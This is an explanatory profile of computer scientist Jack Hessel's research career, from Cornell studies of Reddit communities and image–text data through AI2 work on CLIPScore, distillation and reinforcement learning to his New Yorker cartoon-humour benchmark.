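# Jack Hessel: Career and Research from Cornell to AI2, Samaya AI and Anthropic

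## Who is Jack Hessel, and what did he study at Cornell?

Jack Hessel is an American computer scientist who works on language models and multimodal models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then write, answer questions and follow instructions. A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of data, which in Hessel's research mostly means text with images or video. He received his doctorate from Cornell University in 2020 and is now a researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

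The dates below through 2023 come from Hessel's December 2023 CV. On 20 August 2025, Hessel announced plans on Bluesky to join Anthropic in September.

| Dates | Post or degree |
|---|---|
| September 2010 – June 2014 | Carleton College, BA in computer science and mathematics/statistics |
| August 2014 – August 2020 | Cornell University, PhD in computer science |
| October 2020 – July 2021 | Allen Institute for AI (AI2), postdoctoral researcher |
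| July 2021 – October 2023 | AI2, research scientist |
| October 2023 – summer 2025 | Samaya AI, founding team |
| From September 2025 | Anthropic, researcher |

At AI2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, Hessel worked with Mosaic, the common-sense reasoning team led by Yejin Choi. Two training methods recur in his papers from those years. One is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces outputs, receives scores for them, called rewards, and adjusts to score higher. The other is distillation, which means training a smaller model on text that a larger one has generated. In 2023 he shared a best paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual conference on language processing is also called ACL.

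### Six years at Cornell

Hessel's adviser was Lillian Lee, a specialist in natural language processing. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Learning from Multimodal Web Data* (2020), Hessel credits her patience with making him more comfortable where research has no "right answer". His other steady collaborator was David Mimno of Cornell's information science department. Hessel lists six papers with him between 2015 and 2020 on *Jack Hessel's Homepage*.

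He spent four summers in industry. At Twitter in 2016, he was the first intern on the Cortex team, where he worked on language modelling and on predicting which posts users would engage with. At Facebook in 2017, he worked on personalised language models and on matching images with text. He spent the summers of 2018 and 2019 at Google Research studying video and language together, and that work led to two published papers. In spring 2019, he returned to Carleton as a visiting instructor and taught two courses, Natural Language Processing and Mathematics of Computer Science, to more than fifty undergraduates.

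At Cornell, Hessel studied how online communities behave and what machines can learn from web pages that combine images and text. The two subjects overlap a good deal.

### Online communities

Most of the data on communities came from Reddit, where users can open a forum (a "subreddit") on any subject and vote posts up or down. The votes show what each forum's users like.

New forums often form alongside old ones with almost the same name. In *Science, AskScience, and BadScience*, Hessel, Tan and Lee (2016) searched 975 million posts and comments for pairs of forums whose names differ by a prefix or suffix. They discarded rare affixes and accidental pairs, such as "ru" (Russian) and "rum" (the drink), and kept 572 pairs built from 99 affixes, the most common of which was "s".

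To test whether spinoff forums draw users away from their parent forums, Hessel and his two coauthors matched each user who tried a spinoff with a user of the parent forum who had been about equally active and never tried it. They then compared how active the two were in the parent forum over the next 30 days. Users who had tried a spinoff were generally more likely to increase their activity in the parent forum, by around ten percentage points for spinoffs devoted to an activity, such as mining or trading. For spinoffs devoted to a place, the difference was slightly negative. The researchers rightly make no causal claim, because users with similar past activity can still differ in their interest in the subject. A Bitcoin user who tries BitcoinMining may well have been getting more interested in the subject anyway.

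A post's popularity is hard to study because its score depends heavily on when it went up and who was online. Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017), in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock*, controlled for timing by comparing only pairs of captioned images posted to the same forum in quick succession, at most 30 seconds apart in the two busiest forums. A model then predicted which post in each pair became more popular. Timing features did no better than chance, so the control worked. Models using both image and text features were right 63 to 68% of the time, and outperformed those using the author's history in five of six forums. In the sixth, a nail art forum, the author's history did slightly better (68.4% against 66.4%).

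In his thesis, Hessel wrote that these models generally beat the estimate of human accuracy. On average they do, by about 66% to 64%, but people did better in three of the six forums. The human figures are based on 20 pairs per forum, with a margin of error of about six points, so the safest reading is a draw.

[Correction: the last sentence above should end "so a draw is the safest reading"; the first-person clause is a drafting slip and should be struck.]

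Predicting controversy, where a post draws many votes both up and down, turned out to be a different problem from predicting popularity. In *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, Hessel and Lee (2019) tried to distinguish the posts with the most divided votes from those with the least in six text forums. A post's wording and timing gave 65 to 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Early replies improved accuracy, and in one forum the comments from the first 15 minutes, about four per thread, were enough for a significant gain. Models that relied on what commenters wrote were less accurate in other forums. One trained on AskWomen fell from 65.6% to 55.8% on AskMen, while models that used the speed and branching of replies lost very little accuracy between those two forums. Wording is less reliable because the same phrase can have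 different associations in different forums. For example, "my parents" is associated with controversy in a personal finance forum and with a lack of it in a relationships forum. The study left out posts between the two extremes, so accuracy would presumably be lower on the full range of posts a moderator sees.

### Images and words on the web

Many systems learned from captions that say what a picture shows, such as a cat sitting on a blue bed, but people rarely describe the pictures they post that way. Hessel, Mimno and Lee (2018) measured how closely a word is tied to a particular look in *Quantifying the visual concreteness of words and topics in multimodal datasets*. Images tagged "dogs" resemble each other, for example, while images tagged "beautiful" may show flowers, sunsets or weddings.

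The method places every image in a space where similar images lie close together. For each image that carries a given word, it counts how many of the k nearest neighbours carry the word too, and averages the counts. Common words such as "and" would score well by sheer frequency, so the average is divided by what chance would give:

concreteness = (average count of neighbours sharing the word) ÷ (k × m / n)

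Here n is the number of images and m is the number associated with the word. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are associated with "dogs" and k is 50. By chance, each of these 100 images would have an average of 0.5 neighbours also associated with "dogs" (50 × 100 / 10,000). If the actual average is 20, the word scores 40 (20 / 0.5).

A word's concreteness score depends on the dataset. "London" ranked 9th in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, because annotators wrote it only when they saw Big Ben or a double-decker bus. It ranked 1,110th on the photo site Flickr, where people tag anything they photographed in the city. The scores tracked human ratings of concreteness better than word frequency did in three of four datasets. In the fourth, scanned books from the British Library, neither tracked the ratings.

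Concrete concepts were also easier for retrieval models, which had to find the image for a given text or the text for a given image. This held in all four datasets, but concreteness explained 64% of the variation between concepts on Wikipedia, compared with 15% in COCO and 11% in the British Library books.

The thesis connects this work to the Reddit studies. Hessel distinguishes two goals, "leveraging" web data to build better tools and "understanding" how people communicate with it, and argues that each needs the other. Training methods of the time assumed that a picture and its text show the same thing, so knowing how people actually pair them should lead to better training. Studying those pairings at scale requires better tools. Two of the thesis's four studies serve the first goal. One links individual images to individual sentences in long documents without labelled examples. The other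 captions cooking videos, where the speech transcript can distinguish olive oil from vegetable oil and the images show things nobody mentions, such as the bowl.

The thesis also takes up the critic Roland Barthes's idea of "meaning multiplication", that a picture and a text can mean more together than separately. Hessel noted that computational evidence for it was scarce.

### Do multimodal models combine what they see and read?

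Hessel and Lee (2020) asked in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* whether trained models do any such multiplying. Hessel did the work at Cornell and published it at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, after moving to AI2. He still lists it as one of three representative works in the newer version of *Jack Hessel's Homepage*.

Researchers usually answered the question with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other and with people. If a model that could relate image and text outscored a simpler one that could not, they attributed the higher score to that ability. But the higher-scoring model may just have been better tuned, or better at processing the text alone.

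Hessel and Lee instead compare a model with a stripped copy of itself. Write f(t, v) for the score a model gives to text t with image v. The model is additive if that score splits into one part that depends only on the text and another that depends only on the image:

f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

In an additive model a picture contributes the same amount whatever caption it comes with. Anything else counts as interaction. Their procedure, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), finds the additive scores closest to the model's own. It runs the model on every text in the test set paired with every image, mismatched pairs included, and then computes:

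projected score = (mean of f for this text over all images) + (mean of f for this image over all texts) − (mean of f over all pairs)

Both of the first two means include the overall level, so the subtraction keeps it from being counted twice. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores come as close in squared error.

Take two texts and two images, and a model that scores 1 when they match and 0 when they do not.

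| | Photo of a dog | Photo of a cat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "A cat" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every projected score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The model's original scores distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones, and the projection removes that distinction. If the four scores had been 0, 1, 1 and 2, with one point for a good text and one for a good image, the projection would have left them unchanged.

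Two checks confirmed that the method lowers accuracy where it should. On artificial data that can be solved only through interaction, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. On VQA 2.0 and GQA, question-answering benchmarks balanced to require both the image and the question, the pretrained model LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5% and from 60.3% to 41.0%, respectively.

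Seven datasets from social media followed, none of them balanced in this way. In the table, AUC measures ranking quality, with 50 equal to chance, and F1 combines precision with coverage.

| Task | Measure | Additive linear model | Best interactive model | Same model, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, poster's intent | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram, semiotic relation | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
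| Instagram, contextual relation | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter, text–image relation | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit, popularity | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter, sentiment (603 posts) | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter, sentiment (about 4,000 posts) | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Removing all interaction lowered the score by 0.2 points or less on six of the seven tasks. The exception was the Twitter task on how text and image relate, where the score fell by 2.4 points. In the last row, the interactive model beats the linear model by almost five points, and the projected version keeps nearly all of that gain. The improvement must therefore come from handling each medium better separately, although the usual argument would attribute it to combining image and text.

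The Reddit row uses data from Hessel's 2017 study, which raised the question of whether pictures and captions reinforce or counteract each other. Using both helps predict popularity, but in these models the improvement comes from adding together separate predictions from the picture and the caption.

A high score on a benchmark of this kind is therefore poor evidence that a model relates images to text. Hessel and Lee recommend that researchers report their best model's projected score alongside those of text-only, image-only and additive models. They would keep unbalanced datasets, because rebalancing posts from a social network can hide the patterns a researcher wants to study.

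The result also does not show that the tasks need no interaction between text and images. The projection describes one model on one dataset, and additive models are very limited in principle. With three yes-or-no features each for text and images, an additive model could not perfectly fit any of more than five million randomly sampled logical functions. Hessel and Lee leave open whether the tasks are easy, whether learning interactions takes far more data, or whether the models of 2020 were too poor at processing text and images individually for any interaction to emerge.

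## What did he work on at the Allen Institute for AI, and with whom?

Hessel began at AI2 as a "Postdoctoral Young Investigator" and became a research scientist after nine months. His CV lists Yejin Choi as his host and his subjects as "commonsense reasoning, vision and language, etc." He is connected to the Mosaic team through Choi, who led it and is an author of all eight papers described below. His CV does not mention Mosaic, and the affiliation lines of his papers list only the institute.

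Those papers deal with images and video, distillation, and reinforcement learning. Hessel led or co-led the ones on images and video. He was a co-author, but not the first author, on the rest.

### Images and video

At Cornell, Hessel had shown that a benchmark score can mislead people about how a multimodal model works. At AI2 he took up the related problem of scoring machine-written image captions. The usual metrics reward a caption for sharing words with reference captions that people wrote for the same image, so a wrong caption that uses familiar words can outscore a good one that uses different words.

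People judge captions without references, by looking at the picture. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, did something similar with CLIP, a multimodal model trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. CLIP converts an image into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, and a caption into another. Its training pulls the vectors of matching pairs towards the same direction and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well they line up, and the score follows directly:

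CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the caption's vector and v is the image's. In practice the cosines ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1, and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.75. When reference captions exist, a variant called RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of this score and the caption's cosine with its closest reference.

CLIPScore had a correlation of 51.2 with the 17,000 expert ratings in Flickr8K-Expert, where 100 would be perfect agreement. The best metric that used references reached 50.1, and CIDEr, a standard one, reached 43.9, although both had four or five references per image. CLIPScore's lead over the best of these was small, but it used no references, which is the more useful result. RefCLIPScore reached 53.0.

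CLIPScore did worse than reference-based metrics in some tests. For pairs of correct captions written by people, it matched most raters' preference 56.5% of the time, compared with 65.1% for CIDEr. Those raters saw a reference caption instead of the image, which may have favoured metrics that also rely on references. When one caption contained a wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore scored the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for CIDEr with one reference and 90.6% with four. Reference-based metrics also did better on news captions, which depend on facts outside the picture.

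Researchers still study and use the metric. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) examines how well it works across languages, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) deals with how uncertain its scores are. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it among the metrics for descriptions of traffic scenes.

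Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *MERLOT*, trained a model on 6 million YouTube videos and their automatic transcripts, with no human labels. The model had to match frames to speech, fill in hidden words and put shuffled frames back in order. It set new best results on 12 video tasks. When sorting a story's shuffled pictures to fit the captions, it put 84.5% of pairs in the right order, compared with 78.7% for CLIP, which had learned from still images.

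The Sherlock dataset tests inferences that go beyond what a picture shows. For example, a "20 mph" sign suggests a residential street even if no house is visible. In *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022) collected 363,000 such inferences about 103,000 images, each tied to a visible clue. Their best model scored 27.1 at matching human rankings of the inferences' plausibility, compared with about zero for random guessing and 42.3 for human agreement.

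### Distillation

In ordinary distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible answer. This works for a short list of labels, but free text has far too many possible answers. The AI2 group also wanted to use the large language model GPT-3 as its teacher, and outsiders had no access to GPT-3's full probabilities.

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, worked from samples instead. The teacher writes text, and the student trains to make that text probable:

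loss = average of −log P_student(y), over texts y that the teacher writes

With enough samples, this average equals the quantity that ordinary distillation minimises. The distillation is called "symbolic" because the knowledge passes between the models as readable text, so people can inspect it and remove the bad parts.

West and colleagues wanted a collection of common-sense knowledge about causes and effects, such as that someone who types fast probably took typing lessons. GPT-3 first wrote 165,000 everyday events, following examples in its prompt. For each event, a smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences for each of seven relations, including what the person wanted, needed or felt. Removing duplicates and broken entries left 6.5 million items, about ten times as many as the human-written collection ATOMIC held for the same relations. The estimated cost was $6,000, compared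 with $40,000 for the human version.

At first, raters accepted 78.5% of the machine's items, compared with 86.8% of the human-written ones. West and colleagues therefore had people rate 10,000 items and trained a second model, the critic, to predict their ratings. At its strictest setting, the critic kept 2.5 million items, of which raters accepted 96.4%.

The student models were copies of GPT-2 XL, which is about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. The table shows how often raters accepted each model's inferences about new events.

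| Model | Source of its common-sense training data | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (the teacher) | None, only examples in the prompt | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | Human-written collection | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-3, unfiltered | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-3, strictest filter | 87.5% |

Even the student trained on unfiltered data outperformed its teacher, GPT-3. West and colleagues suggest that training may have evened out some of GPT-3's mistakes, and that the student had to perform only one task. Some of the further gain from filtering may reflect the raters' preferences, since the critic was trained on the same kind of ratings later used to evaluate the models.

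In this study, the group used Hessel's 2020 projection method to remove the critic's ability to relate an event to its inference, and average precision fell from 94.0% to 87.1%. Most of the social media tasks at Cornell had shown no such loss. Here the critic had to reject items like "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt", where each half is fine by itself.

Hessel was second author on a follow-up that turned this collection into conversations. Everyday talk is hard to collect, because people seldom record it and privacy rules protect it when they do. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *SODA*, generated it in three steps:

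1. They took an item from the common-sense collection, for example that moving closer to a goal requires a first step.
2. They put it into a sentence with a name in it, and GPT-3.5 expanded this into a short story. Madeleine takes the first step towards her goal, with encouragement from her coach.
3. GPT-3.5 worked out who would be talking, if the item did not already name two people, and wrote the conversation between Madeleine and the coach.

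Starting from the collection kept the subjects varied. When the researchers sampled conversations from the model without this context, the results were dull. From the 2.2 million conversations generated with it, they removed those with errors, harmful content or non-human speakers, which left about 1.5 million.

Raters compared 300 SODA conversations with 300 from each of two human-written datasets, DailyDialog and BlendedSkillTalk. They preferred SODA on every criterion, including natural flow, except that it had no clear lead over BlendedSkillTalk in how much each reply depended on earlier turns. Kim and colleagues describe the human-written conversations as artificial too, so the result is less surprising and is weak evidence of how SODA compares with real conversation.

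The paper won an outstanding paper award at EMNLP 2023, one of thirty, according to Hessel's homepage. The organisers counted 4,909 submissions, the most the conference had received up to then.

### Reinforcement learning

Language models learn unwanted behaviour from web text, including insults and repetition. A classifier can detect these in a finished text but cannot identify which word the model should change. Reinforcement learning can use the classifier's score to train the model, but the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), was hard to keep stable and needed a second model to estimate future rewards.

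Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, found a way to do the job with ordinary language-model training. For toxicity it went as follows:

1. **Sample.** The model, a version of GPT-2, writes continuations of many prompts.
2. **Score.** Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, rates each one from 0 (toxic) to 1 (not toxic). This rating is the reward.
3. **Sort.** The program ranks all the texts by reward and cuts the ranking into five equal bands. Each band has its own marker.
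4. **Train.** The model practises predicting each text from its prompt plus the marker of its band. It thereby learns what text from each band looks like, bad bands included.
5. **Ask for the best.** The program gives the model new prompts with the top band's marker. The resulting texts join the pool, and the cycle repeats. After training, users put the top marker in front of every prompt.

In step 4, training maximises this quantity:

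log p(y | x, r) − β × KL(p₀, p)

The first term is the log-probability of text y given prompt x and band marker r. The second is a penalty, in which KL measures how far the model's word probabilities p have drifted from the original model's p₀, summed over the words of the text, and β sets the penalty's weight. Without a penalty like this, a model can get high rewards for text that no one would want to read.

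The next table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger language model, and lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

| Model | Toxic, test prompts | Perplexity, test prompts | Toxic, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 61.0% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 4.8% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 1.8% |

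Either method produced most of the drop from 52%, and Quark lost less fluency. The same detector supplied the training reward and the test score, so the human ratings matter. On the test prompts, raters found Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. On the story prompts, they found Quark's text less toxic in 15% and more toxic in 8%.

When Lu and colleagues left out the bad bands and trained only on the best one, toxicity on validation prompts fell further, from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much less varied. They also warn that a model trained with their method inherits the biases of its detector, and that the method does not guarantee safe output.

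Hessel was fourth of eight authors on *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy et al., 2022), which addressed the then-open question of whether reinforcement learning (RL) was practical for language models. The paper introduced RL4LMs, an open-source library for training language models with RL, along with a benchmark called GRUE and an algorithm called NLPO. GRUE has seven tasks, from summarising news to translation, in which models are trained to increase a reward instead of copying a reference answer. NLPO is a variant of PPO that narrows the choice of next word by ruling out words to which an older, periodically updated copy of the model assigns a low probability.

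Their answer was a qualified yes. Supervised training (on examples of good output) followed by RL usually beat either one alone. RL alone did well on tasks the untrained model already had some skill at, such as continuing a film review, but it needed supervised training first on tasks the model could barely do, such as writing a sentence using a given set of words.

The film reviews also show why the drift penalty matters. The reward there measured how positive the continuation sounded. PPO scored 0.60 with the penalty and 0.84 without it, but removing the penalty worsened perplexity from 33.8 to 41.9, because the model raised its classifier score at the expense of readable prose. The new algorithm, NLPO, made little difference on this task, scoring 0.61 against PPO's 0.60. Ramamurthy and colleagues report a more consistent advantage across the benchmark when NLPO followed supervised training.

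These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and practitioners have since moved past the question in the title. The institute, now called Ai2, says the latest addition to its Olmo 3 language models came from "another 3 weeks of RL" on a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Personalized Soups

RL from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model on a single reward that stands for what people prefer in general. But one user may want a short answer in plain words and another a long one for experts. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained a separate model for each preference and merged the ones a user asked for:

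θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Each θ stands for all the parameters of one model, and each w for the weight its preference gets. The merge averages the models parameter by parameter, with no further training. If a parameter is 0.2 in the "concise" model and 0.6 in the "friendly" one, equal weights make it 0.4.

The experiment used three pairs of opposing preferences: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. Six models therefore covered eight combinations. With ten pairs, twenty models would cover 1,024. The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences stated in the prompt.

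GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 53.0% of decided comparisons, while human raters preferred the single model in 56.2%. The human ratings deserve more weight because GPT-4 had also supplied the feedback for training. The case for merging is then mainly that it requires less training. When Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, they trained only two new models, whereas the single model had to be retrained on all sixteen combinations.

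The researchers state two limits. They fixed the preferences in advance, while real users have other preferences and change their minds. GPT-4 also judged the answers from ordinary RLHF to be more helpful in general than the tailored ones.

### Who did what

The order of authors gives a rough guide to Hessel's part in each paper. The notes on shared credit come from his homepage.

| Paper | Hessel's place | Coauthors on at least two of these papers, besides Choi |
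|---|---|---|
| *CLIPScore* | First of 5 | Ronan Le Bras |
| *MERLOT* | Joint first of 8, with Zellers and Lu | Rowan Zellers, Ximing Lu, Youngjae Yu, Jae Sung Park |
| *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* | Joint first of 8, with Jena Hwang | Hwang, Park, Zellers, Chandra Bhagavatula |
| *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* | Third of 9 | Peter West, Bhagavatula, Hwang, Liwei Jiang, Le Bras, Lu, Sean Welleck |
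| *SODA* | Second of 12 | Jiang, West, Lu, Yu, Le Bras |
| *Quark* | Joint second of 8, with Welleck | Lu, Welleck, Jiang, West, Prithviraj Ammanabrolu |
| *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* | Fourth of 8 | Ammanabrolu, Hannaneh Hajishirzi |
| *Personalized Soups* | Fifth of 9 | Ammanabrolu, Hajishirzi |

Lu was Hessel's most frequent collaborator in this group after Choi, and led Quark. Zellers also led MERLOT Reserve, a successor to MERLOT that added sound, which Hessel co-authored. Yu was first author of a 2023 paper that applied RL to multimodal models, whose co-authors included Hessel, Lu, Zellers and Ammanabrolu. Hessel and Hajishirzi were both co-authors of *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a 2023 study of open training data for instruction-following. The study produced the Tulu model that Personalized Soups started from.

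Hessel co-led two other projects in 2023, with people mostly outside this group: Multimodal C4, a public collection of web documents that mix images and text, and VisIT-Bench, a benchmark for models that follow instructions about images. His work with the AI2 group kept appearing after he left, including a 2025 journal article on machine moral judgement with eighteen authors.

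## What did the award-winning 2023 paper on humor test and find?

In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) tested AI models on jokes from The New Yorker's cartoon caption contest. The final version, with results for GPT-4, appeared at ACL in July 2023. The conference received 3,872 long papers, plus shorter ones, and named this one of the three best.

Hessel was the paper's first author, and his seven coauthors were Ana Marasović, Jena Hwang, Lillian Lee, Jeff Da, Rowan Zellers, Robert Mankoff and Yejin Choi. Lee had been Hessel's doctoral adviser, Choi was his host at AI2, and Mankoff was The New Yorker's cartoon editor for many years. Hessel had started the project at Cornell.

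### The contest and the three tasks

Each week The New Yorker prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in captions, often thousands of them. The editors pick three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. Hessel and his coauthors gathered 14 years of these contests, with 704 usable cartoons. For about 250 of the later contests, they also had more than 114 million reader ratings of the entries as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny".

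In the matching task, a model gets a cartoon and five captions and has to pick the one written for that cartoon. The other four were finalists in other contests, so they are good jokes, but for different cartoons. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

One cartoon, by Drew Dernavich, shows people around a table with enormous mugs. The correct caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" The wrong ones are a craving for cream cheese, a remark that Bob has come straight from work, a complaint about carry-on luggage, and a question from someone at a window about whose right is meant. The correct caption names nothing in the picture, so choosing it by reasoning requires noticing that the mugs are far too big, knowing that people put milk in coffee, and working out that this much coffee might take a whole cow's worth. A model that only matched breakfast words might pick the cream cheese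 caption.

In the ranking task, the model sees two captions for the same cartoon, a finalist and a less successful entry, and has to pick the finalist. For the mug cartoon, the weaker entry is "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", which also fits the picture. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some finalists were the editors' picks and others were the crowd's favourites, so the researchers scored the two groups separately.

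For the third task, the model explains the joke, and judges compare its explanation with one written by a person. Hessel wrote most of the 651 human explanations himself, at about 60 words each, because crowdworkers' explanations were unsatisfactory. He called the result "a novella that I would encourage no human to ever read" in *A.I. Hype Hosedown*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Because Language.

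Multimodal models saw the cartoon itself, while language models got a description written by people. It covered where the scene takes place, what it shows and what is odd about it, with links to relevant Wikipedia pages. Using descriptions tested whether models could understand the joke without having to interpret the image.

### Scores for matching and ranking

The table gives accuracy in per cent. T5-11B is a language model with 11 billion parameters. In the fourth row, a multimodal model called OFA first described the cartoon, and T5-11B then answered from that description.

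| | What it had of the cartoon | Matching | Ranking, crowd's favourites | Ranking, editors' picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| T5-11B | Nothing, only the captions | 19.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Image | 62.3 | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| OFA with T5-11B | Image | 51.8 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| T5-11B | Human description | 70.8 | 62.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | Human description | 75.1 | 64.8 | 69.8 |
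| GPT-4, shown five examples | Human description | 84.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| People | Image | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

On matching, the best model given the cartoons themselves scored about 32 points below people. GPT-4 came within ten points, but with the help of human descriptions. The human scores come from three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, who each tried about 100 items per task.

The cartoon descriptions raised T5-11B's matching score from chance to 70.8%, so matching depends on relating the caption to the cartoon. On ranking, they added only 2.9 points for the crowd's favourites and 1.1 for the editors' picks. Without any information about the cartoon, T5-11B predicted the editors' picks about as well as people did. Much of its ranking score therefore came from the wording of the captions, the kind of shortcut Hessel and Lee had warned about in 2020.

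### Explaining the joke

Judges preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in 67.7% of comparisons. GPT-4 therefore failed the test Hessel and colleagues had set, which required judges to show no preference, but the gap was closing quickly. In a similar earlier test, judges had preferred the human explanation to fine-tuned GPT-3's 87.8% of the time. Judges also preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's in 93.0% of direct comparisons.

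All three judges preferred the human explanation for 39 of the 130 jokes, and GPT-4's for eight. In those 39 cases, GPT-4 had usually misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a man in a cave, and in the caption the speaker expresses a dislike of modern architecture. GPT-4 thought the modern architecture was the hole, but the joke is about the cave.

Two things weaken the comparison. The judges often disagreed, scoring 20.9 for agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4 also worked from a description, while Hessel could look at the cartoons, so part of the human lead may come from seeing the picture. In the podcast he mentioned a cartoon of a couple drinking wine, with the cartoonist's huge pen in the corner and the caption "My life's a joke". He believed the description included the pen but doubted that ChatGPT had recognized it as the most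 important thing in the picture.

### Does a high score show understanding?

The usual objection to a test like this is that a high score doesn't amount to understanding. The paper's title puts "Understanding" in quotation marks for that reason, and Hessel largely accepts the objection. In remarks to Cornell's press office, which Neuroscience News republished as *Can Robots Crack a Joke?* (2023), he said it was defensible to claim that no machine can truly understand, because understanding is a human thing. He added that, whether or not the machine understands, "it's still impressive how well they do on these tasks".

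On the podcast Because Language, Hessel called the tasks "necessary, but not sufficient". Anything that understood New Yorker humour would do well at them, but doing well would not prove that it understood. Models in 2023 still trailed people, so he could put off the question of whether a model that did well understood the humour, and he admitted to dodging it. He had started the project sure that models could not do such tasks, but they did better than he expected.

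In a separate interview in the same episode, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raised an objection about how language models learn, which a better score would not resolve. She retold a thought experiment that she and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers on separate islands message each other by telegraph, and a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies in one speaker's place. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker says a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with two sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never connected the signals with bears or sticks. Bender argues that a language model is in the same position because its training gives it the form of language without the meaning.

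The caption contest is a difficult case for this argument. The cow joke seems to require knowledge of mugs, milk and cows, yet GPT-4 matched 84.5% of captions to cartoons from text alone. A defender could reply that people have written so much about milk and coffee that a model can pass by learning form alone. Some of Hessel's remarks are consistent with this reply. He said that people underestimate what is on the web, including whole communities that explain jokes, and that companies pay people to write further training examples, which outsiders never see. But he did not think the models were purely memorising, and he found it surprising that learning to predict the next word could support so many tasks. He expected images, sound and video to improve models' capacity to "understand" the world, but left it unclear whether he meant the word literally.

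Hessel also warned that people can trust a decision too much because an automated tool made it, and that one dangerous output in a million may still matter. He was "cautiously optimistic" about some uses of these models, such as describing web images for blind readers. When the host asked what he would forbid if he were king of technology, Hessel said that anyone releasing a language system is "not allowed to not listen to people".

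### Results since 2023

Models have improved on all three tasks since then, though by different amounts.

Narad, Suresh and colleagues argue in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) that the 2023 tasks mix getting the joke with sharing the audience's taste. Their benchmark, HumorBench, tests only whether a model gets the joke. The model reads a description of a cartoon and explains the caption. GPT-4o then checks the explanation for one to three points that any correct answer must include. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." The explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word has a double meaning.

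OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of these points and about 60% of the 100 that models missed most often. GPT-4o's grading was slightly lenient, so the true scores are probably a little lower.

Matching the audience's taste proved harder. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a humour expert check explanations by the earlier OpenAI model o1-preview. The expert judged more than 85% of them good. When GPT-4o was given these explanations and asked to choose between a top-ten caption and one ranked around 1,000th, it was right only 76% of the time. Asking it to act as a contest voter barely helped. Training it on voters' preferences from 279 contests helped much more, and with corrected cartoon descriptions it reached 82.4% on 100 other contests. Zhou and colleagues say this matches human experts, although they also cite an expert score of 90%.

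In 2023, explanation was expected to be the hardest of the three tasks. By 2025, models lagged on ranking instead, and the fix was more data about one magazine's readers. This suggests that their trouble with ranking had a lot to do with not knowing that audience.

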